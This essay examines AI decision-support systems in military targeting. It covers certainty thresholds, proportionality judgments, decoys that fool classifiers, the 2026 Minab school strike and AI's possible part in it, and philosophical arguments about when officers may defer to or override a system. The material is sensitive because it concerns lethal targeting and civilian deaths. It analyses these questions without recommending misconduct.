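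An officer has to settle at least six questions before she strikes a van and the man driving it, whether or not she notices all of them.

| Question | Can someone check the answer? | What a track record would measure |
|---|---|---|
| What is this object? | Yes, with a visit or a better image | How often the system is right |
| Who is this person? | Usually for a name, less easily for membership of a group | How often it is right, given a definition of membership |
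| Does that status make an attack lawful? | Only against the opinions of lawyers | How often it agrees with those lawyers |
| What harm to civilians is expected? | Yes, over many strikes, if someone counts the dead | How close the forecasts come |
| Is that harm excessive? | No | At most, how often it agrees with other commanders |
| Is the attack necessary now? | In part | How good the forecasts behind it are |

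Questions about objects are the easiest to check. Somebody can go and see whether a van carries a rocket launcher. They can also check a man's name through documents or relatives. Whether he belongs to an armed group is harder to check, because someone first has to define what counts as belonging.

A person's legal status is partly a matter of interpretation. Under Additional Protocol I, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and lawyers disagree about how long that participation lasts and about who counts as a member of an armed group rather than a civilian. A tester could compare the system's answers with those of a panel of lawyers, but the same system would score worse against a stricter panel.

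Expected harm is a forecast, and one strike that kills five people does not refute a forecast of two deaths. But if 100 strikes with that forecast kill 350 people in total, the forecasts are too low. A track record of these forecasts could exist but mostly doesn't, because militaries rarely count the people their strikes kill.

Whether a strike is necessary depends partly on predictions that can be checked, such as whether a launcher will have moved in an hour, at least when someone leaves the launcher alone and watches it. It also depends on whether destroying the launcher would help win the war, which is harder to check. Steven Feldstein, a former American official interviewed in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), says that targeting systems do not address whether more and faster strikes bring strategic success. By July 2026 the American commander had reportedly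 told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still attacking American forces in the region in late November.

### One label, several answers

The officer usually sees a single label, such as "militant", rather than six separate answers. She can easily read several answers into it: that this is a particular man, that he meets somebody's definition of membership, and that the law allows an attack on members. The label may have been tested only for the first.

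The label "target" also depends on a threshold of certainty that somebody chose. Suppose a system gives a man a calibrated score of 0.8 for being a fighter. One headquarters sets its software to display "target" at 0.7 and above, and another sets it at 0.9. With the same evidence about the man, an officer at the first sees "target" beside his picture, while an officer at the second sees "unconfirmed".

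The two headquarters differ in how bad they consider a mistake to be. A threshold of 0.7 makes sense when a wrong strike is about 2.3 times as bad as a correct one is good, and a threshold of 0.9 when it is nine times as bad. If 200 people in the district score 0.8, the headquarters using 0.7 lists all of them, 160 fighters and 40 civilians, while the one using 0.9 lists none of them.

The officer at the first headquarters has adopted someone's view of how many civilians it is acceptable to kill by mistake, though she may think she has only deferred to a machine on a question of fact. She may not know whose view it was. It could have been her commander's, or that of an engineer who never changed the default.

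Philosophers of science call this problem inductive risk. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid value judgments, because accepting a hypothesis means deciding that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave other people to act on them.

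Jeffrey's advice suits a targeting system quite well. The software could display 0.8 next to the threshold and the name of the person who set it, which would give the officer something to disagree with. Some choices would stay hidden, because whoever labelled the model's training examples also had to decide whether a militia's cook was a fighter.

### Whether the harm is excessive

In *Proportionality under Pressure*, a policy note for an international commission on military AI, Dorsey (2025) warns that decision-support systems may reduce the proportionality judgment to a computation.

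Her argument starts from the "reasonable commander" standard, which requires legal reasoning, ethical judgment and an understanding of the situation, often under time pressure. Militaries already give commanders many numbers, including casualty estimates, blast radii and risk matrices. AI supplies more of them, faster and for more targets. A commander who gets used to this may gradually stop exercising judgment and approve attacks that look justified by the figures but break the law.

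Dorsey discusses the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, a number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs more senior approval. If a headquarters sets it at ten, a junior commander can approve a strike expected to kill eight civilians. The cutoff treats killing eight civilians to stop a rocket crew that is about to fire on a town the same as killing eight to destroy an empty lorry, though the second would almost certainly be excessive. The cutoff is meant to settle who decides, but a tired staff could easily come to treat it as the number of civilians they are allowed to kill.

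The usual reply is that an estimate can inform the judgment without settling it. Dorsey herself accepts that some of these tools may help protect civilians, and she cites Wen Zhou and Anna Rosalie Greipl, who argued on a Red Cross blog that such software can give valuable input to legally required decisions but should never replace human judgment. A commander without the software's estimate still has to estimate how many people will die, and may do so less accurately. Estimates can also reveal inconsistent decisions, such as accepting twelve expected deaths to strike one fuel depot but refusing three for a similar one.

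Dorsey claims that no estimate can settle whether harm is excessive. This seems right, because an estimate of deaths doesn't include what the deaths should be weighed against, or how to weigh them. Dorsey also claims that people will rely on the numbers instead of using their own judgment, which only evidence about how people behave can establish.

A cleverer challenge to the first claim is that a model might be able to learn the legal test, which refers to what a reasonable commander would conclude. Engineers could ask 50 experienced commanders to judge thousands of past cases, train a model on their verdicts and measure how well it predicts the majority view in new cases. The model would then have a track record of sorts on excessiveness.

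But the record would only measure agreement with those 50 people. If they had all grown used to accepting too many deaths, the model would score well by reproducing their mistake, and no later discovery could expose that mistake the way a visit exposes a misidentified van. The model might still be useful as a warning, because a commander about to approve a strike that 48 of the 50 would refuse ought to reconsider.

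### Prediction and judgment

Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay (2022) made a more general version of this distinction in *Prediction and Judgment*, an article on AI in war. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. They use "prediction" to mean filling in missing information, including information about the present, such as what a shape in an image is. Judgment means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. In the example of the 1,000 flags, the 90 per cent was a prediction and the value of −3 or −7 assigned to a wrong strike was a judgment.

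They argue that AI makes prediction easier, which makes good data and human judgment more valuable, much as cheaper coffee raises the demand for milk. Automation should work well where data are good and people are clear about what they want, but war often lacks both conditions.

Most of the six questions call for either a prediction or a judgment. Identifying an object and estimating how many civilians a strike will harm are predictions, while deciding whether that harm is excessive is a judgment. Questions of lawfulness and necessity require both.

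It describes current software less well. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that in March 2026 the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said Maven also picks out the friendly unit best positioned for a strike and generates courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. Someone has to decide what counts as merit before options can be ranked by it.

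Suppose a system offers two options for attacking a launcher. A nearby aircraft could drop a large bomb at once, with a 90 per cent chance of destroying the launcher and four expected civilian deaths. Another aircraft could arrive later with a smaller bomb, with a 65 per cent chance and one expected death. All four figures are predictions. If destroying the launcher is worth as much as preventing V civilian deaths, the first option is worth 0.9V − 4 and the second 0.65V − 1, so the first is worth more only if V is more than 12. If the system ranks the options on these figures and puts the large bomb first, its ranking in effect treats destroying the launcher as worth more than twelve civilian lives, even if nobody entered that value.

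Goldfarb and Lindsay could reply that the judgment is still human if people make it in advance and build it into the software. That is fair for a system with explicit weights, provided the officer knows them, since she would then be following her headquarters' judgment about a launcher's worth. It is less convincing for a large language model that drafts a recommendation, because its weighting comes from its training and perhaps no one chose it. Prediction and judgment are still different kinds of question, but the officer can't assume that the machine only predicts and leaves the judging to her. She would do better to ask it for the four predictions and rank the options herself.

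### Where a good record runs out

Even on a question with a checkable answer, a good record shows that a system is reliable only under the conditions tested. A system's validated scope is the set of questions, places, data and model version for which someone has tested its reliability. Under Lange's domain-mismatch condition, a user no longer defers automatically outside that scope. The early Maven models, which did badly in new terrain, show how much the place can matter. A new version of a model also needs its own test.

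The age of the data is easier to overlook. A model can classify an image correctly and still be wrong about the building because the image is old. Testing the model on labelled images measures only how well it identifies what they show, not whether the site is still the same. Suppose a database holds 1,000 sites and 2 per cent of them change use each year. After seven years, about 130 will have changed, but every site will keep its original score unless engineers have designed the scores to fall as the data age.

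An enemy can also make a model's test record misleading. Suppose a model flags 90 per cent of genuine launchers, and the enemy builds three wooden copies of each launcher that fool it just as often. Of ten launchers and 30 copies, it flags nine launchers and 27 copies, so only a quarter of these flags are correct. The test results are still true of the ordinary traffic from which the testers drew their cases, but the enemy is now choosing what the model sees. If he parks the copies in villages, strikes on them will kill civilians. A headquarters can test the model against decoys it has thought of, but this helps only until the enemy thinks of others.

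### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab during morning lessons. According to Just Security, Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school three times. After the first strike, the principal reportedly moved the pupils to a prayer room and called their parents to collect them, but the second strike hit the prayer room.

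Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, reports that the local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, and that other investigators counted 157, including 123 children. Iranian state media put the toll at 182. Shalev adds that only the United States fires Tomahawks in that war, and that Admiral Cooper conceded in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

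Reports largely agree on how the school became a target. The building once lay inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. A wall separating it from the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Air Force Times. The school had its own website. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without correcting the database. Just Security reports that officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, then built the coordinates from the old data without checking them against current images.

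The mistake was therefore about what the object was, the easiest of the six questions to check. That mistake probably determined the answers to the other questions too. If the building is part of a naval base, an attack on it looks lawful, few civilians should be inside, and there is little civilian harm to weigh. The deaths of 120 children would not have required a bad judgment about proportionality.

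### What AI had to do with it

In the first weeks, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and that it was probably a common kind of human error in war. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached the same conclusion from its own sources a week later. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. Central Command declined to discuss AI's role while the inquiry was under way, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By November, however, O'Connor was summarising media reports that blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and an over-reliance on AI.

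Accounts of what the software did that day also differ. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Both could be loose descriptions of the same process, since a "point of interest" that an officer accepts becomes a target.

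The explanations are partly compatible. AI probably did not produce the wrong label, because the American classification of the site seems to predate the Maven Smart System. Software may still have selected the site from the database or moved it up a list, but there is no public evidence either way. The pace may also have mattered. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Feldstein says operators have exceedingly little time to review each one. Staff may also have trusted an old entry more because it reached them through a new system.

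The same thing can happen without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the director of the CIA blamed outdated maps and databases. Stale intelligence is therefore enough to explain Minab, though it may not have been the only cause. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors.

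### The inquiries

Within a week of the strike, the first two stages of a standard damage assessment indicated that the United States was responsible. The third stage, a review of all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). An American official told CNN that an independent investigation had replaced this stage. That investigation delivered its findings to Central Command in April. The official attributed the further delay to failures that went back years and involved many layers. One of CNN's sources said that the command had restricted access to the findings. CNN noted that the investigation's interviews could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes to avoid similar mistakes. The Pentagon had still not published the findings on 26 November.

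A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in a September report that the United States had intentionally targeted the school building, and rejected the possibility that missiles meant for the neighbouring base had hit it by accident (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that this was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack.

This account may still be compatible with the American officials' claim that the strike was accidental. The missiles could have hit exactly the building that was chosen, while the people who chose it believed it belonged to the base. The legal argument then depends largely on whether they did everything feasible to verify that belief. The wall and the website are strong evidence that they did not, and "reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply.

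Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. American doctrine includes a procedure for this, called target vetting, but it is optional. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone began vetting the school as a target.

Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Even after such a disaster, it makes sense to have software check whether a site has changed since its last review, because the answer can be verified, the software can go through thousands of sites, and a false alarm takes up only a few minutes of an analyst's time. The Decoder mentions one proposal, an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps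 that would flag anomalies for a person to examine. Lewis says that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them. Such a check would also need a rule that stops the strike until somebody has dealt with the flag, because some of the people planning the Minab strike already had reason to doubt their information, if the reports of ignored warnings are right.

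## Whether the person who kills must make the judgment personally

The case for following a targeting system has so far rested on its reliability. Some people object that a person who kills must judge for herself that the killing is justified, and that she may not hand that judgment over even to a system that never makes a mistake.

### Applying the independence condition to killing

Raz's independence condition leaves room for this objection. An objector can argue as follows:

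1. Nobody has authority over a person on matters where deciding for herself matters more than deciding correctly.
2. Whether to kill someone is such a matter.
3. An officer who strikes because a system recommends it has not decided for herself.
4. So the system has no authority over her about whom to kill, however reliable it is, and she acts wrongly if she treats its recommendation as settling the question.

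The first premise is the independence condition. According to Kirby, its chief purpose is to recognise the value of a person's autonomy. Raz describes autonomous people as "part creators of their own moral world", who partly determine what is valuable for them by taking on projects, commitments and relationships. A woman who let an algorithm choose her husband would lose some of this autonomy even if the algorithm chose well.

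That explanation makes the second premise hard to defend, because the life at stake in a strike belongs to someone else. Read literally, the premise implies that an officer does better to kill the wrong man on her own judgment than to spare him by deferring to the system. Hardly anyone believes this. A more plausible view is that a killing must be correct and the person who carries it out must have judged for herself that it is. This view doesn't need the independence condition, since it doesn't rank deciding personally above deciding correctly, but it would still rule out a strike based only on the system's output.

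Armies do not observe even this weaker requirement. A gun crew fires at coordinates without judging who is there, because somebody else has. The sixteenth-century theologian Francisco de Vitoria set a limit on such deference, holding that no order could make it lawful to kill people one knows to be innocent. Estlund disagrees, arguing in *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007) that a soldier may have to obey if suitable political institutions have made an honest attempt to decide whether the war is just. If he is right, a person can sometimes kill on another's judgment. But his argument depends on institutions that take responsibility for the question. A ranked list of targets is not such an institution, although the headquarters that adopts the list may be.

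The third premise is too broad. An officer can rely on the system to identify a man carrying a rocket launcher and still judge for herself whether this justifies killing him. She hands over the decision only if she defers to the system on whether to strike.

The objection therefore needs a reason, other than the officer's own autonomy, why the person who kills must judge the killing personally. Philosophers have looked for one in the nature of moral understanding, the killer's motives, and what she owes the person she kills.

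### Taking a moral verdict on trust

*Against Moral Deference* (Covaci 2019) begins with a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Howell, in which Google releases an app called Google Morals that answers any moral question. A diner, unsure whether the pleasure of a steak justifies the animal's suffering, asks the app and follows its answer. People rely on Google for facts all the time, but many feel that something is wrong with relying on it for moral answers, even if the app is reliable.

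Alison Hills, another philosopher, explains this by arguing that the diner may now know he shouldn't eat the steak but doesn't understand why, so he can't explain his choice or work out the answer to a slightly different question. His choice also lacks moral worth, which is the credit people earn by doing the right thing for the reasons that make it right. An officer who approves a strike because software has labelled the expected harm "not excessive" is in the same position. She could not tell the families of the dead why those deaths were acceptable, and she is no better prepared to judge the next strike.

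Defenders of moral deference, such as David Enoch, reply that avoiding wrongdoing matters more than the officer's understanding or moral credit, neither of which is worth somebody's life. If she has good reason to think that another source is less likely to wrong people, relying on her own judgment instead puts them at extra risk.

This reply seems right, but it assumes that she has found a source with better moral judgment. She will rarely have grounds for thinking so, because nobody has a set of correct answers about when harm is excessive to check a source against. When a system has an established record, that record is usually about facts. Philosophers distinguish "pure" moral deference, in which a person has the relevant facts and still takes someone's word for what is right, from "impure" deference, in which she relies on someone else for the facts. Hills objects to the pure kind. An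 officer who accepts the software's estimate that four people are in a building, and then decides whether destroying it is worth their deaths, has not deferred on the moral question.

Covaci finds the usual explanations of why a single act of deference is wrong unsatisfactory, and looks instead at repeated deference. Each time a person defers, she passes up an occasion to deliberate, so she neither exercises nor develops her capacity for it. Covaci counts this as a real loss that other considerations can outweigh. An officer who makes one such decision in her career loses little. One who accepts forty verdicts a night for a year may no longer recognise excessive harm when she sees it, which harms, among others, the civilians whose fate she has to decide when the software fails. This is a good reason for a headquarters to have its officers regularly reach their own verdicts, but it does not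 show that an officer may never follow a better judge on a particular night.

### The killer's reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that a person who kills in war should do so for the right reasons. They give the example of a racist who joins the army to kill members of a group he hates. He obeys the laws of war and kills only people he is permitted to kill, yet an army that knew about him would have a reason not to send him. They think an autonomous weapon has a related fault, because it has no beliefs or desires and so cannot kill anyone for the right reasons. They consider this fault serious, but think a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh it.

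Purves and Jenkins, writing later with Skerker in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, point out that this argument "cuts both ways", because a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers kill from evil motives, the argument is a reason to replace them with machines.

In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman discusses Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who told a combat stress team that he had no interests "other than killing Iraqis". The army kept him on duty, and he later took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl and killed her parents and six-year-old sister. Schieman blames both Green and the leaders who let a man so plainly unfit keep serving. He thinks commanders who send out autonomous weapons are likewise responsible for what they allow those weapons to do.

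Unlike the software, an officer who approves a recommendation can act for reasons, so it matters which reasons she acts for. Suppose she strikes because a man is about to fire rockets at a town, and she believes this because the system has a good record of recognising launchers. Her reason is the threat to the town, and the system has supplied her evidence for it. Similarly, a juror who relies on a fingerprint report convicts the defendant because he committed the crime, not because there was a report. But if the officer strikes because the man was at the top of the list, her reasons include nothing about the man himself. The right-reasons argument is an objection only to this second case.

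### Respect for the person killed

The philosopher Robert Sparrow starts from Thomas Nagel's idea that, even in war, what one person intentionally does to another "should manifest an attitude to him rather than just to the situation". Sparrow takes this to require the attacker to acknowledge the features that make the other person a legitimate target, and so to accept that he might have turned out not to be one. Sparrow thinks that when an autonomous weapon selects someone, in a sense nobody decides whether that person should live or die.

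In *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, an essay in The Strategy Bridge, the retired American colonel C. Anthony Pfaff gives the example of a machine that judges criminal cases. It might take in more evidence than any human judge, but it could not put itself in the defendant's place and ask whether it would have done the same. A human judge can discover during the trial that something nobody had listed in advance is relevant, and this leaves room for mercy. Soldiers, too, sometimes spare people they are permitted to kill. Pfaff worries that machines would take away this chance to do good in war.

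The main reply is that ordinary weapons would fail the same test. A crew that launches a cruise missile at a building hundreds of miles away knows nothing about the individuals inside. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *Robots and Respect*, argue that autonomous weapons do not really differ from accepted ones in this respect. They add that where sending soldiers would be permissible, sending autonomous weapons instead is consistent with respect if it would kill fewer civilians.

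Sparrow's second argument relies on convention. Mutilating a corpse causes no suffering, but it is wrong because people widely understand it as contempt for the dead. He thinks public revulsion at killer robots gives their use a similar meaning, and cites opinion surveys. Skerker and colleagues don't think such surveys can settle the matter. The argument is also hard to extend to decision support, since the surveys concerned robots that kill, and people may feel differently about an officer who reads a screen and then decides.

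### What combatants owe each other

Skerker and colleagues agree with Sparrow about the disrespect but trace it to a different source, an implicit contract between soldiers. Normally everyone has a right that others not try to kill them. On their account, people who volunteer for military service give up that right towards enemy soldiers who fight by the rules, and in return gain permission to attack those soldiers. Without this exchange, soldiers on either side would wrong enemy soldiers by doing their duty to their own country.

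They argue that a soldier can give up this right only to "duty-bearers", agents who can have duties and understand them as moral ones. A permission to kill is a permission to choose whether to kill, and only something capable of restraining itself for moral reasons can hold it. A machine can follow rules about whom to attack, but in their view it cannot grasp what a life is worth to the person living it, because it has no life of its own to value or lose. So soldiers have never given up their right to a machine, and an officer cannot pass her own permission on to one, just as an accountant whose client lets her see confidential papers may not send them to another firm. They think a wounded soldier has no grounds to resent an enemy who shot him within the rules, but could reasonably resent an officer who sent a robot to do it.

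Skerker and colleagues extend this to civilians. They argue that people who want their own army to defend them must accept that enemy attacks on military targets will sometimes kill civilians, but only if someone who understands the value of those lives has weighed them with appropriate reluctance. They would say that a person and a machine had performed different actions even if both had calculated that three deaths were acceptable and then attacked.

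This contract is hypothetical, a model of what soldiers could reasonably accept. Skerker and colleagues concede that many philosophers reject the equality between the two sides on which it depends. Haque is one of them. Even someone who accepts the model might dispute its terms. Soldiers benefit from facing enemies who understand what killing means, but they would also benefit from facing attackers who always recognised a surrender. Skerker and colleagues leave open whether the contract outweighs such gains in accuracy.

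### When an officer still approves

All these arguments were written mainly about autonomous weapons. How far they apply to decision support depends on what the approving officer does.

| Argument | What it requires | The officer judges the target herself | She approves without judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right reasons | Someone acts on what justifies the killing | Met | Not met |
| Respect | Someone considers the person who will die | Met | Not met |
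| Contract between soldiers | A duty-bearer does the targeting | Met | Unclear |

Pfaff says in The Strategy Bridge that people who decide for themselves whether to act on a decision-support system's output maintain respect for those they kill. This is plausible for the officer who judges the target, although the software influences her by choosing which people she considers. Pfaff also notes that a machine that weighs more factors may still weigh only reasons to harm someone, not reasons to refrain. An officer will find it harder to weigh both if her screen shows a confidence score and a suitable munition, but not that the man walked his daughter to school that morning.

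The last entry in the table is unclear because two claims by Skerker and colleagues conflict here. They say that the capacity to act for moral reasons is what matters, whether or not the person exercises it. An officer who approves a list without reading it has that capacity, so she would satisfy the contract. But they also say that permission to harm does not include permission to outsource the harming, and she seems to have outsourced everything except signing the approval. They say that a missile officer on a submarine makes the targeting decision, although he may know little about the people he will kill. In his case, however, other people chose the target, and they too were duty-bearers. If software chooses a man as a target and the officer approves the choice without thinking, no duty-bearer may have considered him.

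These arguments therefore support requiring that at least one person consider each target, with enough time to do so, rather than banning decision support. MacIntosh (2021), in *Fire and Forget*, draws the opposite conclusion from similar cases. Some people in military decision chains, he observes, already have roles so mechanical that they have no real power to decide, yet they still carry the guilt for the deaths. He would spare their consciences by giving the job to a machine. An objector could equally well propose giving them back the power to decide.

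### The claim not to be killed by mistake

The people an officer might attack probably care more about whether she correctly judges who is a legitimate target than about whether her killing is respectful or well motivated. A civilian has a right not to be killed, and his most urgent claim against any potential attacker is that she take care not to mistake him for a fighter. If she refuses a more accurate method because she wants to make the judgment herself, she exposes him to a greater risk of being killed by mistake.

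MacIntosh defends autonomous weapons by asking readers to choose between a morally bad human who would kill someone undeserving and a morally good robot that would kill only someone deserving. He says everyone would choose the robot, and concludes that what matters is "meaningful moral control", by which he means that the right thing happens, rather than "meaningful human control". He allows that death by machine might be bad in itself, but argues that it can still be justified, just as people are right to accept the pain of grabbing a hot doorknob to escape a fire, even though pain is also bad in itself.

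MacIntosh also doubts that being killed by a machine is undignified. A man dying of thirst would not refuse water from an automated supply drone just because no human had chosen to help him, and MacIntosh asks why harm should be different. He suggests that some people would find a machine easier to face than a person who could show mercy but won't.

The comparison with the water seems weak. Nobody has to justify giving water to the man in the desert, because he has no complaint against anyone who does so. Killing him does require a justification, and it matters who can give one. The choice between the robot and the bad human also assumes that the robot kills only people who deserve it, which is what a headquarters would find hardest to establish. With real systems, the choice is between different rates of error, and the errors harm different people.

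Some people value a human decision at the last moment because the attacker may learn something from facing what she is about to do. MacIntosh cites Martha Nussbaum's view that a person who has planned a killing may find, when the time comes, that justice requires mercy. He answers that an officer can learn such things afterwards by studying film or talking to witnesses. An officer can learn this way, but too late to spare the person she has killed.

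A civilian killed by mistake also has a claim that somebody answer for his death. *Autonomised harming* (Eggert, 2023) considers how to weigh the promise that machines will do less harm against the value of holding someone to account afterwards. The conflict is less sharp with decision support than with autonomous weapons, because an army can use the more accurate software and still have an officer who answers for the strike.

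### The man on the roof

Suppose an officer is watching video of a man mending a water pipe on a roof. She mistakes the long metal tube he is holding for a rocket launcher, takes him for a fighter, and is ready to strike. The system correctly marks him "civilian, do not strike". She can't see why, but its record on images like this one is much better than hers.

If she has to act on her own judgment, she kills him. His family would take no comfort in hearing that she had looked at him as an individual and made up her own mind.

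None of the arguments for personal judgment gives the operator a reason to strike. She has mainly taken a fact about a tube on trust, so Hills's objection barely applies. Sparing the man on the software's recommendation may earn her little moral credit, but it neither wrongs nor disrespects him. She also doesn't need the permission that soldiers give one another, because no one needs permission not to kill.

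If the verdicts are reversed, she sees a man with a water pipe and the system recommends a strike. If she follows it, she kills someone she believes to be a civilian because software has classified him as a fighter. All the objections apply here. Her evidence may still favour the system, but she will have to justify the killing to him, or to his family, and "it is usually right" is a poor answer if she cannot say what it was right about.

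### Deferring to "strike" and deferring to "do not strike"

The two kinds of deference also have different effects on who dies. Suppose the officer must classify 100 fighters and 100 civilians. As in the example of the 1,000 flags, she classifies 70 per cent of each group correctly, the system classifies 90 per cent correctly, and their errors are independent.

| Policy | Fighters struck | Civilians struck |
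|---|---|---|
| She always follows her own judgment | 70 | 30 |
| She always follows the system | 90 | 10 |
| She follows "do not strike" but judges every "strike" herself | 63 | 3 |
| She follows "strike" but judges every "do not strike" herself | 97 | 37 |

Following only the system's "do not strike" advice saves 27 civilians and lets 7 more fighters escape, compared with relying on her own judgment. Every civilian who dies under this policy would also have died if she had relied on her own judgment. If she also follows "strike" advice, she hits 27 more fighters and 7 more civilians. She had correctly recognised all 7 as civilians, and kills them only because she deferred.

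This matters for Pfaff's argument that using a more precise system can itself show respect. He borrows from the philosopher Arthur Applbaum the idea that someone acts for a person's sake if she follows a principle that is sometimes to that person's advantage and never to his disadvantage. Among these 100 civilians, following only the system's "do not strike" recommendations passes this test, but always following the system fails it, because that saves 27 of them and kills 7 others who would otherwise have lived. Pfaff could answer that the test should apply to the risk each civilian runs beforehand, which falls from 30 per cent to 10. That is a fair answer if the risk falls for everyone. But if the system is worse than the officer at recognising men who carry pipes, their risk rises, and she cannot say that she adopted it for their sake.

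The laws of war are similarly asymmetric. Haque, whom Parry and Viehoff quote, says that these laws specify only what combatants may not do. Nobody thinks a soldier wrongs a civilian by sparing him merely because the law forbids the attack, even though the soldier has not judged the case for himself. But a soldier cannot justify a killing merely by pointing out that no rule forbade it. An officer can treat a reliable "do not strike" like one of these prohibitions. A reliable "strike" gives her evidence, but she still has to find the reason that justifies killing this man.

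Fighters who escape when she holds fire may kill people, which complicates the difference between following "strike" and following "do not strike". If only civilian lives are counted, following "do not strike" is worthwhile in this example unless each escaped fighter would kill about four civilians. Following "strike" against her own judgment becomes worthwhile once escaped fighters would kill about one civilian for every four who escape. If each would kill one civilian, following the system is worthwhile in both cases.

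To reject that result, she has to believe that killing 7 people she has recognised as civilians is worse than failing to prevent a larger number of deaths. Many people believe this, and the arguments about reasons and respect help explain why. But people who live within range of a rocket launcher have a claim on her too. If she spares its crew because the system returns "do not strike", and the rockets then hit a town she was there to defend, the townspeople can ask whether anyone considered them before she held her fire.

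## When to override the system

An officer who rejects every recommendation she disagrees with is not deferring to the system. If she identifies 70 of 100 vehicles correctly and the system identifies 90, overriding it whenever they disagree, whether or not it recommends a strike, leaves her with 70 correct, the same as without the system. If she never overrides it, she gets 90 correct, but nobody catches the 10 errors, even the absurd ones.

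She would do better if she could spot some of the system's mistakes without judging every vehicle herself, since the system judges vehicles better than she does. Suppose a warning sign appears in 4 of the 10 cases the system gets wrong and in only 1 of the 90 it gets right. Signs this reliable are hard to find, but if she overrode the system only when she saw this one, she would be right in about 93 of the 100 cases.

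### Clear mistakes and great mistakes

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz distinguishes great mistakes from clear ones. A great mistake is far from the truth, while a clear mistake is one that a person can recognise without going back through the reasoning behind it. His example is a sum of about thirty numbers. If only one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, anyone can see at a glance that the total is wrong, even if it is out by less than one. Another total may be out by several thousand, and the only way to find out is to add up the column again.

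If people could override an authority whenever it made a great mistake, they would have to redo its work each time to check for one, which would defeat the purpose of following it. An exception for clear mistakes avoids this problem because people can recognize them without redoing the work. Raz argued that his theory could accommodate such an exception, but he took no position on whether clearly wrong directives are still binding.

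A targeting recommendation is clearly wrong if it puts a tank in the middle of a lake, or gives one launcher two positions forty kilometres apart at the same minute. The mistake at Minab was great, but it would not have been clear to someone who had only the old database entry. Anyone with a recent image could see the wall between the school and the naval compound. A headquarters can therefore make some great mistakes clear, for example by displaying the newest image and its date beside each recommendation.

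A recommendation can be surprising without being clearly wrong. The whole-number total is impossible, but rockets in a bread van are only unlikely, and an enemy has good reason to do unlikely things.

### The broken leg

The American psychologist Paul Meehl described a different reason to override in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In his example, a formula uses a few facts about a professor to predict a 90 per cent chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would now disregard the formula, because although it may be right about professors of his age and temperament, it doesn't account for broken legs.

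The same can happen with the van at the crossroads. Suppose the system gives a 90 per cent chance that it is a rocket carrier, or odds of nine to one, and the officer then sees customers queuing at its back doors. If she would see this at one rocket carrier in 100 and at half of all delivery vans, the odds fall to 0.18 to one, or a probability of about 15 per cent. Suppose instead that she notices only that the driver looks relaxed. If half of rocket crews and 70 per cent of delivery drivers look relaxed, the probability falls only to about 87 per cent. Both facts are new to the system, so both could count as novel evidence, one of Lange's four reasons to reconsider, but only the queue is strong enough evidence to resemble the broken leg.

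People tend to see too many "broken legs", or exceptions that justify overriding a formula. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) reviewed research comparing clinicians with formulas. They concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula do so too often, introducing more errors than they correct.

### Whether overrides help

The best evidence on overrides outside the laboratory comes from American bail hearings. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who could depart from an algorithm's recommendation about whether to release a defendant before trial. A judge's overrides are hard to score because nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. But cases reached the judges more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. The economists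 could therefore use the records of people whom some judges released to estimate the risk posed by similar people whom others detained. They then tested whether a judge's overrides did better or worse than the algorithm would have done.

About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than it. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less to highly salient events.

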